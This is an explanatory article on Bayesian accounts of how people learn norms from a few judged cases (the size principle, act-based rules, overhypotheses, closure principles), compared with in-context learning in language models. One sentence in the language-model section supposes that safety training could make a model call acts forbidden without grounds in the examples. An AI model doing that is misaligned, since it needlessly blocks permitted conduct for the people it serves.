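# Learning norms from a few examples: Bayesian models of people compared with language models

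## Learning a norm from a few judged cases

A norm is a rule about which acts are permitted or forbidden for some group. People learn many norms without anyone stating them, by seeing someone object to an act and inferring what else would draw an objection. Psychologists and philosophers have explained this with Bayesian models, in which the learner weighs candidate rules against the cases seen so far. Researchers now give similar problems to language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants, to test whether they generalize from a few examples as people do.

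Suppose a newcomer joins a shared workshop that has eight tools, four of them powered. In the first week, the newcomer sees members reprimand three people, one for carrying a drill outside, one for a sander and one for a jigsaw. Nobody explains why. A person can carry a tool outside, leave it there after someone else took it out, or stand by while someone else takes it out. With eight tools, that makes 24 kinds of event. At least three rules fit what the newcomer saw.

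| Rule | Kinds of event it forbids |
| --- | --- |
| Do not carry power tools out | 4 (carrying out any of the four power tools) |
| Do not carry any tool out | 8 (the same, plus the four hand tools) |
| Do not let any tool be outside | 24 (all of the above, plus leaving a tool outside or letting someone take it) |

The rules are nested, so each wider rule forbids everything the narrower ones forbid. The first two are act-based rules, which forbid doing something but not letting it happen. The last is a consequence-based rule, which forbids an outcome whether a person causes it or lets it happen.

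A labeled case is a described act together with the verdict on it. The newcomer has three labeled cases, and every rule in the table gives the right verdict on all of them. Logic alone would not eliminate any of these rules even after a hundred more reprimands over power tools. The rules disagree only about cases the newcomer has not seen, such as a hand saw taken out the door or a drill that someone else left in the yard.

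The same gap appears in experiments. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed people an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. They pointed out four members of one group, each wearing a ribbon, with the words "This is against the rule." The rule might apply to anyone wearing a ribbon, to everyone in that group, or only to members of that group who wear ribbons.

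A learner can go beyond the examples only if it found some rules more plausible than others beforehand. Suppose the newcomer instead treats every possible way of sorting the 24 kinds of event as a candidate rule, which gives 16,777,216 candidates, and holds them all equally probable. Three reprimands eliminate the candidates that permit those three acts. Of the candidates left, exactly half forbid carrying out the fourth power tool and half permit it. The same is true of every other unseen event, so the newcomer has learned nothing about any of them. Adding a preference for narrow rules doesn't help, because the best-scoring rule then covers only the examples, as Partington and colleagues note, following earlier work on word learning.

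### Bayes' rule and the verdict on a new case

The Bayesian account makes those expectations explicit. A hypothesis is one candidate rule that might lie behind the verdicts. Its prior is how probable it is before the learner sees the examples, and its posterior is how probable it is afterward. The likelihood runs the other way: it is how probable the examples are if the hypothesis is true. Write h for a hypothesis and D for the labeled cases. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

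p(h | D) = p(D | h) × p(h) / Σ p(D | h′) × p(h′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses h′ under consideration, and makes the posteriors add up to one. To judge a new act y, the learner adds up the posteriors of the hypotheses that cover it:

p(y is forbidden | D) = Σ p(h | D), over every h that forbids y

Suppose one newcomer starts with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three workshop rules, from narrowest to widest. Another, who used to run a lending library where everybody paid for lost tools, starts with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Assume for now that people carry tools out for reasons unconnected with the rule, so that a rule has a likelihood of 1 if it fits all the verdicts and 0 otherwise. All three rules fit three reprimands over power tools, so neither newcomer's probabilities change. The two wider rules forbid carrying out a hand saw, so the first newcomer gives a probability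 of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 that it is forbidden, and the second gives 0.8. Only the widest rule covers a drill that someone else left in the yard, so for that case they give 0.2 and 0.5.

Now suppose the members reprimand someone for carrying out a hand saw. This eliminates the narrowest rule and raises the probabilities of the other two proportionally, so the newcomers' answers about the abandoned drill rise to 0.4 and about 0.63. If the members had instead said that the hand saw was fine, only the narrowest rule would have remained, and the two newcomers would have agreed completely. Explicit permissions are informative, but Partington and colleagues point out that children often learn what a rule covers without being told what it doesn't cover.

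The simplest likelihood is all-or-nothing. A more realistic one allows for the members sometimes forgetting to give a reprimand. Another assumes the examples are drawn from the acts the rule forbids, so it favors narrower rules among those that fit (the size principle).

### From numbers and words to moral rules

Researchers applied these formulas to learning concepts and words before applying them to norms. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum told eight people that a computer program accepted some whole numbers up to 100 and rejected others. They saw one or more accepted numbers and rated how probable it was that the program would accept each of 30 others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two as nearly certain to be accepted and gave all other numbers a probability near zero. The set of even numbers fits those examples just as well, and so does the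 set of all powers of two except 4 and 32. After seeing only 16, people spread their ratings more widely, giving somewhat higher ratings to numbers that seemed similar to 16.

The summing formula reproduces both patterns. Verdicts are all-or-none when one hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability, and graded when many share it. Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 47% for a version that kept only the best-scoring hypothesis. This is good evidence for the averaging, though the sample was small and much was built into the model. Bayes' rule scores hypotheses but does not generate them, so Tenenbaum supplied 5,083, chosen for their psychological plausibility. The model also had two adjustable parameters.

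In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) applied the approach to how children learn words. A child who hears someone use "dog" for Max, a Dalmatian, could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals, or Max himself. In earlier theories, the child eliminates wrong meanings one by one, but this rules out none of these four. Xu and Tenenbaum instead gave each meaning a score and tested the predictions on adults and children in three experiments.

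Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, then applied this kind of learning to moral rules. They used it to explain the fine distinctions people draw between acts, as an alternative to explanations based on emotion or an innate moral grammar. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people inferred an act-based rule after seeing a single violation, in which one person intentionally caused an outcome. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a broader model, in which a child infers from a few noisy observations how much weight adults give to the interests of kin, friends and strangers. They argue that children face a larger version of the workshop problem. Children need abstract principles and cannot learn case by case, because they will have to judge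 people and situations that nobody they know has met.

The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) raised an early objection. It accepts the account for arbitrary rules, but argues that moral rules should serve a purpose and that a learner who looks for the purpose can extend or repair the rule. In the workshop, if the members object because tools go missing, a drill left in the yard overnight matters however it got there, and the widest rule looks more likely. A Bayesian modeler can build this reasoning into the prior, but the formula doesn't help the modeler come up with it.

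*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) discusses the 2021 book that develops the theory. It adds that the evidence in these models is mostly what parents or society count as a violation, which may not be a good guide to ethics. The models explain how someone learns what a group forbids, but not whether the group is right to forbid it.

### Language models and labeled cases in a prompt

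A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its outputs depend on a large number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. That text includes many workshop rules and arguments about borrowed drills, so a language model starts the newcomer's problem with something like strong prior expectations.

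Pretraining also affects a model's answers in unwanted ways. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. A model judging a norm could similarly favor whichever rule people write down most often.

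Developers then train the model further, partly so that it follows instructions. Safety training teaches it to refuse or avoid certain conduct. This may matter here too, since a model trained to be cautious could call an act forbidden for reasons unrelated to the examples.

In-context learning occurs when a model changes its behavior in response to its prompt, without any change to its weights. The term became common with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. Its prompts typically gave 10 to 100 worked examples before a new problem, and larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the process as a form of pattern completion, as when a model is given a few English sentences with their French translations and then translates a new English sentence.

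Labeled cases go into a prompt the same way. For the workshop, a researcher would describe the place in a sentence or two, list the drill, the sander and the jigsaw with the verdict "forbidden" after each, and end with the hand saw, leaving its verdict blank. The researcher would then read the model's answer or compare the probabilities it assigns to "forbidden" and "permitted". Repeating this for all 24 kinds of event would show how far the model extends the rule.

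Learning norms matters in practice because AI systems are starting to work in places with their own rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a care robot to a new member of staff at a care home, who has to learn unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining cannot supply such norms because there are too many, they change too fast and they are often arbitrary.

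Li and colleagues tested language models in simulated communities with 50 arbitrary norms, which a model could learn only by watching and by seeing who was penalized. The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials. The best human performance on each norm, averaged across half of the norms, was 88.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of trials, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm rather than following it.

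### Three questions about a match

The claim that a language model "learns norms like a person" could mean that its verdicts match people's, that its verdicts match a Bayesian model's, or that it reaches its verdicts by the computation the Bayesian model describes. The third would require something inside the language model to function as priors and posteriors.

People do not always match a Bayesian model. In the island experiment, when the four violators all came from a group making up 20% of the population, adults applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time. A model with equal priors on the narrow and the wide rule predicted about 0.1%, so a language model could not have matched both the adults and this Bayesian model. A prior that favored wide rules would bring the model's prediction closer to the adults' answers, so calling a learner "Bayesian" is not very informative without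 stating the priors.

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave five language models Tenenbaum's number problem and a version that used cities instead of numbers. They had judgments from 606 people and a Bayesian model to compare with the language models' answers about numbers. They had no human data for the cities, so that half of the study could test the language models only against the Bayesian model.

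Verdicts alone are much weaker evidence about the computation. Ku and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Bayesian models of people mostly describe the problem and its ideal solution. Tenenbaum suggested that the brain might approximate this ideal with separate processes for rules and for similarity. A language model's procedure is hard to find by inspection because training sets billions of weights automatically. Researchers still disagree about whether the procedure behind in-context learning is itself Bayesian.

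A Bayesian model is still useful if a language model turns out not to learn norms the way it does. Ku and colleagues argue that departures from the ideal solution show which behavior needs another explanation. In the workshop, a language model might forbid the hand saw because it has weighed three rules, or because a hand saw is a lot like a jigsaw. Both methods would give the same verdict on the saw, but they could well give different verdicts on the drill in the yard.

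## The size principle and the scope of a rule

An all-or-nothing likelihood can't distinguish between the three workshop rules. But the drill, the sander and the jigsaw are all power tools. If the members object to people carrying any tool out, about half of the reprimands should involve hand tools, and three power tools in a row looks like a coincidence. The size principle quantifies how unlikely that coincidence is.

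Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, explain the size principle with a dice example borrowed from Nichols and colleagues. Someone has either a four-sided or a ten-sided die and rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. Either die could produce this sequence, but the probability is 1/4^8 with the four-sided die and 1/10^8 with the ten-sided die. The sequence is therefore about 1,500 times as probable with the four-sided die.

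### Why random examples favor narrow rules

A rule works like a die if each example is an independent random draw from the events it forbids, with every such event equally likely. Psychologists call this assumption strong sampling. A rule h that forbids |h| kinds of event then gives each of them a probability of 1/|h|. If n examples all fit the rule, their likelihood is

p(D | h) = 1/|h|^n

and if any example falls outside the rule, the likelihood is 0. The workshop rules forbid 4, 8 and 24 kinds of event, so one reprimand over a power tool has a likelihood of 1/4, 1/8 or 1/24. With equal priors, dividing each of these by their sum gives posteriors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. After three reprimands the likelihoods are 1/64, 1/512 and 1/13,824, and the narrowest rule has nearly 90% of the probability.

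| Reprimands seen | No power tools carried out | No tools carried out | No tools outside | Probability that carrying out a hand saw is forbidden | Probability that leaving someone else's drill outside is forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 0.217 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 0.115 | 0.004 |

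Each reprimand doubles the odds of the narrowest rule against the middle one and multiplies its odds against the widest by six. These changes soon outweigh the learner's priors. The newcomer who used to run a lending library initially gave the widest rule a probability of 0.5, but after three reprimands gives it only about 0.01. The preference for narrow rules comes entirely from the likelihood, so a learner who expects wide rules can still infer a narrow one.

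Children seem to do something similar with words. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word for one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, but those who heard it for three Dalmatians applied it only to Dalmatians (described in Lopez, 2018, *Learning Moral Rules*).

The calculation changes if the examples were chosen differently. Suppose the newcomer wants to borrow a drill, a sander and a jigsaw, asks a member about carrying each of them out, and hears "forbidden" three times. All three are still power tools, but only because the newcomer wanted power tools. This is weak sampling, in which someone picks the cases without regard to the rule and then learns the verdicts. The all-or-nothing likelihood applies, so all three rules stay at one third. The probabilities stay at 0.667 for the hand saw and 0.333 for the abandoned drill, however many power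 tools the newcomer asks about.

A learner who fails to narrow a rule has made a mistake only if the examples were drawn at random from the cases the rule covers. The same holds for a language model given three labeled cases in a prompt.

### The argument for act-based rules

People commonly judge it worse to cause a harm than to let the same harm happen. Nichols and colleagues proposed that the size principle could explain how children come to interpret rules this way, and Nichols, in *Rational Rules*, built the proposal into a general theory of moral learning. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

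1. The candidate rules are nested, with the act-based rule inside the consequence-based one.
2. When children hear that someone has broken a rule, it is nearly always because of something the person did.
3. Children weigh candidate rules roughly as the size principle requires, without being aware of it.
4. So children will conclude that the rule is act-based, and given their evidence this is a rational conclusion.

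The conclusion is conditional on the evidence. A child who hears people blamed for letting an outcome happen should infer a consequence-based rule instead.

Nichols bases the premise about what children hear partly on recorded conversations with children. May reports that adults in these conversations often tell children only what they should or shouldn't do. Partington and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of parent-child talk by Wright and Bartsch, which suggests that young children rarely get explicit instruction about moral rules. When they do, it is usually "no!" or "don't!". Both findings fit the premise, though neither measures how often parents object when a child lets something happen.

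Nichols and colleagues also ran experiments with invented rules. According to *Learning social rules*, when people saw violations in which someone's act caused an outcome, they extended the rule to other acts and outcomes of the same kind, but not to someone who failed to prevent the outcome. They counted such failures as violations only when the examples included them.

This shows that people can learn either kind of rule from examples, as the argument requires, but it is weaker evidence for the size principle. A learner who only judged new cases by their similarity to old ones would give the same answers, since failing to stop something doesn't look much like doing it. The size principle also doesn't easily explain why people needed only one violation to infer an act-based rule. In the workshop, one reprimand over a drill moves a learner from even odds between "no tools carried out" and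 "no tools outside" to only 3 to 1 in favor of the first. People who settle on an act-based rule after one example probably expected one already, and Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation is an overhypothesis learned from earlier rules.

A better test would keep the examples the same and vary the size of the competing rules. This is hard with acts and omissions but easy with groups of people, because an experimenter can set the size of each group.

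### Rules for one group and rules for everyone

Partington and colleagues did this with their island of Hibbles and Glerks. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 inhabitants, where the violators' group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the population. About 35% of each group wore ribbons. In one 20% version, for instance, 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wore ribbons, and the four violators were all Glerks. The adults then judged other islanders with and without ribbons, as well as a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. They also stated the rule in their own words, then repeated the task with hats. The researchers also tested 120 children aged five to eight over video calls, using only the 20% and 80% versions.

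The size principle predicts that people will restrict the rule more when the violators all come from a small group. Many psychologists think people automatically assume that a group's norms stop at its boundary. If this assumption alone explained how people restrict the rule, the size of the group shouldn't matter, because the two groups dressed alike in every version.

After four violations, the probability of the inclusive rule (the one that binds everyone) in the unbiased model, which has equal priors, is β^4/(1 + β^4), where β is the share of islanders who belong to the violators' group. For the 80% group this is 0.41/1.41, or about 0.29. The table compares the model's predictions with how often people applied the rule to a ribbon wearer from the other group.

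| Violators' group as a share of the island | Unbiased model | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | – |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults' answers move in the right direction, and so do their answers about the visitor. They applied the rule to the visitor 42% of the time in the 20% version and 72% when the island had only one group.

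The children's judgments differed greatly by age. In the 20% version, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to the other group 66% of the time, compared with 38% for seven- and eight-year-olds. The older children restricted the rule to the violators' group in 33% of usable trials in the 20% version and 18% in the 80% version. The younger children did so in 8% and 15%, respectively, so their judgments showed no sign of the size principle. The children's own statements of the rule seem to fit the theory a little better, since 45% were narrow in the 20% version, compared with 31% in the 80% version.

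A bigger problem is that no single prior fits the size of the adults' response. Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior that favors inclusive rules, which might be a learned expectation that norms apply broadly or a tendency to give a wide rule extra credit whenever it fits the evidence. If the percentages in the table stand for probabilities, matching the 20% version requires prior odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of the inclusive rule, more than the 200 to 1 that Partington and colleagues gave the most biased learner in the 2020 paper. The 50% version requires odds of about 10 to 1, and the 80% version a little over 2 to 1.

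A learner's prior shouldn't depend on which group the violators turn out to belong to, let alone change a hundredfold. People may find rules aimed at small minorities especially implausible, but it seems more likely that they gave the four violations much less weight than four independent random draws would deserve. Inattention or confusion probably also explains some of the gap, since about 10% of the adults in the 20% version didn't apply the rule even to another ribbon wearer from the violators' own group.

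Ribbons and hats also have little to do with morality. Partington and colleagues chose them for that reason, but they cite earlier work in which children treated moral norms as binding on everyone and conventions as binding on one group. The prior for a rule against hitting could therefore be quite different from the prior for a rule against ribbons.

### Reprimands as a sample of violations

Learners have reason to give examples less weight if they might not be a random sample. In reply to a reader, Lopez explains that the likelihood reflects what the learner expects to observe, including that the examples will be random and representative. In the island experiment, people watched an experimenter's video in which four violators were pointed out, and had to guess how the experimenter had picked them.

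Everyday reprimands are probably even less random. Someone walking out of the workshop with a drill is much easier to notice than someone not bringing one in. Suppose the members hold the widest rule but only notice people carrying tools out. Then every reprimand will be for one of the eight carrying events, whether the rule is "no tools carried out" or "no tools outside", so both rules have an effective size of 8. With equal priors, three reprimands over power tools give posteriors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The probability that leaving the drill in the yard is forbidden is then 0.1 instead of 0.004. Further reprimands for carrying tools out could never distinguish the act-based rule against taking any tool from the consequence-based one.

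This matters a great deal for Nichols's argument because adults say "don't!" to a child who is doing something. Parents who cared only about outcomes would probably say it in much the same situations as parents who cared only about acts. A shortage of complaints about omissions is evidence for an act-based rule only if parents who minded omissions would have complained about them.

If the person giving the examples is trying to teach, the bias is in the opposite direction. A teacher who objected to abandoned tools and had three examples to give would surely use one of them on an abandoned tool, so their absence gives the learner even more reason to narrow the rule. Nichols uses this idea, called pedagogical sampling, elsewhere in the theory. According to Paladino's (2023) review of the book, the idea predicts that people who learn only prohibitions will assume that everything else is permitted,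 and people who learn only permissions will assume that everything else is prohibited. Parents are sometimes teaching and sometimes just trying to prevent damage, and a child would have to work out which.

### Where the candidate rules come from

The size principle can be used to compare rules only after someone has decided which rules to compare and how to count the cases they cover. Ways of letting something happen are harder to count than islanders. The workshop has 24 kinds of event because leaving a tool outside and standing by while someone takes it count separately. If they count as one kind, there are only 16, and the widest rule's posterior after three reprimands is 0.014 instead of 0.004. Splitting omissions more finely, such as by separating leaving a drill out for an hour from leaving it out overnight, would lower the posterior again. The narrower rule always gains because the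 rules are nested, but how fast it gains depends on how the learner divides events into kinds.

The list of candidate rules matters even more. The island model included two, but some children proposed others. Of the 198 rules that children stated clearly enough to classify, ten applied only to certain members of a group, and four were reversals such as "Glerks cannot wear hats, but Hibbles have to wear hats". In the version with seven ribbon-wearing Glerks, the size principle with equal priors would make a rule against just the four violators about nine times as probable as a rule against all seven. Few children suggested such a rule. Something other than the size principle made them ignore a rule that fit the evidence better, and the model gets the same result only because its designers left that rule out.

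### Rules about what people fail to do

Many ordinary wrongs are unintentional. May lists unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays, and argues that a theory of moral learning should fully explain the wide rules against such wrongs as well as narrow rules.

Nichols can easily accommodate such rules. A single reprimand for leaving a drill in the yard eliminates both act-based workshop rules, so a learner who gave the widest rule any probability would adopt it at once. But this answer makes the premise about what children hear harder to defend. If failures of care are as common as May suggests, children presumably hear about them too, in reprimands such as "you didn't say thank you" and "you left the gate open". Their evidence would then be less one-sided than the argument requires.

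A defender of the theory could reply that children might learn positive duties, such as saying thank you, separately from prohibitions. That is plausible, but the theory would then cover less of morality than it seemed to, and it would still need an explanation of how children tell the two apart.

May also doubts that children learn the exceptions to rules from statistics and testimony alone. Nobody tells a child exactly which lies are acceptable. In May's view, people notice that white lies go unpunished and that being told one doesn't hurt much, so reinforcement probably plays a part. This example may still fit Nichols's account, because if every lie that draws a reprimand is harmful, the size principle favors a rule against harmful lies over a rule against all lies.

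### The dispute with moral nativism

Nichols's main opponents are moral nativists, who think that people are born with mental abilities specific to morality. John Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) develops a comparison between moral judgment and grammar that the philosopher John Rawls had suggested. Noam Chomsky had argued that children hear too little speech to learn grammar without innate help, and Mikhail makes a similar argument about morality.

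Lopez, who worked with Nichols on the 2016 paper, explains Mikhail's argument with two well-known cases. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it will kill one. Most also think a bystander may not push a large person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five. These judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, according to which causing harm as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing it as a side effect. To judge this way, people have to keep track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery. Parents don't explain any of this to children, so Mikhail concludes that it must come from an innate moral faculty.

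Nichols replies that children do have enough evidence, because statistical learning can extract a lot from a few examples. The account of double effect has the same form as the account of doing and allowing. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms. May contrasts making a classmate cry to create a diversion with making a classmate cry as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. If children hear only about intended harms, the size principle favors a rule against intended harms alone. That assumption is more doubtful than the one about acts, since many parents also scold children for harm they caused by being careless.

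Lopez suggests that children see the distinction between acts and omissions directly, for example when an adult scolds a child more harshly for taking someone's cookie than for not sharing. The adult objects to both, so the child learns from the harsher scolding that taking is worse, and doesn't need the size principle.

Nativists have several good answers. Nichols's hypotheses already contain concepts such as intention, cause and agent, and the theory doesn't explain where children get these concepts. The theory shows how children could learn a distinction, but Mikhail claimed that such learning is unlikely, not that it is impossible. The rules in the experiments are also much simpler than the ones nativists have in mind, such as the duty to rescue or the prohibition on taking unreasonable risks with other people's safety.

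The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Lopez accepts that some early social capacities are probably innate, and denies only that they have to be specifically moral. Nichols argues that act-based rules are easy to follow and enforce, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement because, as May points out, a nativist can give the same reason for why such rules evolved.

They differ more clearly over what would happen if the evidence changed. Paladino stresses that, on Nichols's account, different evidence should lead to different rules, so children who often heard people blamed for letting harm happen should grow up with more consequence-based rules. The experiments with omissions show that adults can learn such a rule in the laboratory. But these adults already have a full set of moral concepts, so their success is weak evidence of how a three-year-old would first acquire the distinction.

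May suggests that if AI systems fail to learn moral rules under the conditions children are in, that might count against Nichols. Today's language models can't provide this test because pretraining gives them far more language than any child hears, including a good deal of philosophy about trolley problems. A language model that infers an act-based rule from three labeled cases could have learned from pretraining to expect such a rule, so its success wouldn't show that "no!" and "don't!" are enough for a child.

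## What earlier rules teach about new ones

People readily infer an act-based rule from a single violation, which suggests that they already expected such a rule. In the models so far, the modeler writes this expectation into the prior. A hierarchical Bayesian model explains how a learner could acquire it. The learner infers each rule from its labeled cases and, at a higher level, infers what the rules of a place are generally like. This higher-level inference then provides the prior for the next rule.

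The philosopher Nelson Goodman called such a general belief an overhypothesis and illustrated it with bags of marbles. Someone who has emptied several bags and found each one uniform in color needs to draw only one blue marble from a new bag to conclude that the rest are blue. If every earlier bag held mixed colors, that one marble would tell them very little about the rest.

Write θ for what the rules of a place are like, and D₁ to Dₙ for the labeled cases about n earlier rules. The prior for a hypothesis h about the next rule is then

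p(h | D₁, …, Dₙ) = Σ p(h | θ) × p(θ | D₁, …, Dₙ), over every θ under consideration

Suppose the newcomer to the workshop believes that in nine places out of ten, 90% of the rules are act-based, and that in the remaining place 90% are consequence-based. Before learning any of the workshop's rules, the newcomer gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 that any one of them is consequence-based. The newcomer then learns for certain that the rules on sawdust, lights and open windows are consequence-based. For instance, members object when someone leaves sawdust on the floor, whether that person made the mess or walked past it. A consequence-based rule is nine times as probable in a place where most rules are consequence-based as in one where most are act-based, so each of the three rules multiplies the odds that the workshop is the first kind of place by nine.

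Finally, the newcomer sees one reprimand for carrying a drill outside and weighs "no tools carried out" against "no tools outside". The size principle still favors the act-based rule by 3 to 1.

| Consequence-based rules already learned | Probability that most workshop rules are consequence-based | Probability that the tool rule is consequence-based, before any reprimand | The same, after one reprimand over a drill |
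| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The last column is also the probability that leaving someone else's drill in the yard is forbidden. After the same reprimand, a newcomer who knows none of the other rules would probably leave the drill there, and one who knows all three would probably bring it in. A learner without the higher level would keep the probability in the top row however many of the other rules it knew, because a rule about sawdust contains no information about tools. The hierarchical model differs in predicting that learning carries over between rules with no content in common.

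### Shifting the expectation of act-based rules

Ayars and Nichols tested the prediction in three studies. In one, participants first learned either three rules that prohibited producing an outcome or three consequence-based rules, which prohibited allowing it. They then learned a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In another study, this expectation was stronger among people who had learned three consequence-based rules than among those who had learned one. The table has the same pattern, with 0.25 after one rule and 0.73 after three.

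In the remaining study, some participants saw laws against intentional acts, and others saw strict liability laws, which punish people even for accidents. Those who had seen the strict liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too. Causing something by accident is quite different from allowing it to happen, so people can evidently form expectations about more than one feature of a rule.

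Participants who had just counted three omissions as violations may instead have carried on in the same way out of habit. Comparing one rule with three doesn't exclude this, since three rules also give more practice. Ayars and Nichols describe the study with laws as a subtler manipulation, so habit is less likely to explain its results.

They use the results to support their larger claim that people expect act-based rules because most of the rules they have learned were act-based, not because of an innate bias. The studies are weaker evidence for this claim. An innate bias could also change in response to contrary evidence, so a shift in the laboratory doesn't show whether people's original expectation was learned or innate.

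The shift in participants' expectations was also too large to come from adding the new rules to a lifetime's total. If an adult had already learned 1,000 rules, 100 of them consequence-based, three more consequence-based rules would raise that adult's expectation only from 10% to 10.3%, which no ordinary experiment could detect. More likely, participants treated the experiment as a new place that might have its own kind of rules, as the newcomer does in the workshop. That is sensible, but it means the studies mostly show how people adapt to a new set of rules. Testing the claim about upbringing would require comparing children who grew up with different mixtures of rules.

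### When no rule covers an act

Nobody in the workshop has mentioned eating lunch at the workbench. A newcomer could assume that members may do whatever no rule forbids (the principle of natural liberty) or only what some rule allows (the principle of residual prohibition). Philosophers call these assumptions closure principles because they settle cases that the rules don't cover.

Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, proposed that people learn which principle applies from the kind of rules they hear. Participants learned rules that either prohibited or permitted certain acts, then judged an act that no rule mentioned. In the first study, with 114 participants, those who had learned prohibitions tended to think the new act was allowed, while the answers of those who had learned permissions didn't differ significantly from chance. A second study, with 49 people,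 found the same pattern. In a later study with 93 people, the two groups differed sharply, and a third group, which had learned both kinds of rule, answered much more like the prohibition group.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023) and got clear results in both directions. Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where an older mouse teaches the others the only two Rules of Mice, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. Eighty adults read either two permissions or two prohibitions, and another 40 read that mice must visit both barns. All of them rated a visit to the green barn on scales from 1 to 6.

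| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The answers in the top row don't follow logically from the rules. Neither rule forbids the green barn, yet people rated it as forbidden. They seem to have wondered why the older mouse would bother to permit two barns if mice could go anywhere. This fits pedagogical sampling, which assumes a teacher who picks informative rules to mention. Some participants in Gaus and Nichols's experiments explained their answers this way. One wrote that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that."

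The strength of the inference depends on how many of the forbidden things the teacher mentions. Suppose each barn is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, and the teacher mentions 90% of the forbidden ones. If the teacher doesn't mention the green barn, the probability that it is allowed rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. If the teacher mentions only 10% of the forbidden barns, it rises to about 0.53. The participants could infer a lot from an omission, since the story told them that the list was complete. A child whose parent shouts "don't!" near a stove can conclude much less about the rest of the kitchen, because the parent isn't trying to list everything that is forbidden.

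Learners can also draw inferences from whether a teacher states permissions or prohibitions. If a place forbids 20 acts out of 1,000, listing the prohibitions is far quicker than listing the permissions. A learner who hears only prohibitions can therefore infer that forbidden acts are the exceptions, and one who hears only permissions can infer that permitted acts are. Someone who had met many places where prohibitions were the exceptions might come to expect natural liberty in a new place before hearing any of its rules. Nichols treats the liberty principle as something people learn by the same general methods as the expectation of act-based rules.

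*Unspoken Rules* (2018), a further set of experiments by Nichols and Gaus, found that people who had learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to assume that a new act was allowed. This tendency was weaker when the act was potentially harmful. People evidently consider more than the rules they have been given, and would more readily assume that they may eat lunch at a workbench than that they may use an untested solvent.

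The results in the bottom row of the table are less clear. Adults who had learned obligations didn't think the green barn was forbidden, but their ratings of it as permissible weren't significantly above the middle of the scale. In preliminary results from 103 children aged four to six, Stegall and colleagues found that children who had learned obligations drew the opposite conclusion from adults. Older children were also more likely than younger ones to infer from two prohibitions that the green barn was okay. If children start without a firm closure principle and acquire one over these years, they may be learning it, but it could also be an innate principle that matures.

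Since people can learn either principle, Gaus and Nichols also ask which one a society should want. They favor natural liberty for open societies, where new situations arise constantly and people would explore less if they needed permission for everything. They discuss a worry they find in the philosophers Rainer Forst and Stephen Macedo, that this gives liberty an unjustified initial advantage over equality and other claims of justice. The learning experiments have no bearing on that dispute.

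### Learning how much other people count

Much of morality doesn't look like a list of forbidden acts. A person who has to choose between helping a brother and helping five strangers needs to know how much each of them matters. The model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in which a child infers this from adults' choices, starts with a selfish person, whose utility (a number for how good a situation is by that person's standards) is just that person's own welfare:

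U⁰ᵢ(s) = Rᵢ(s)

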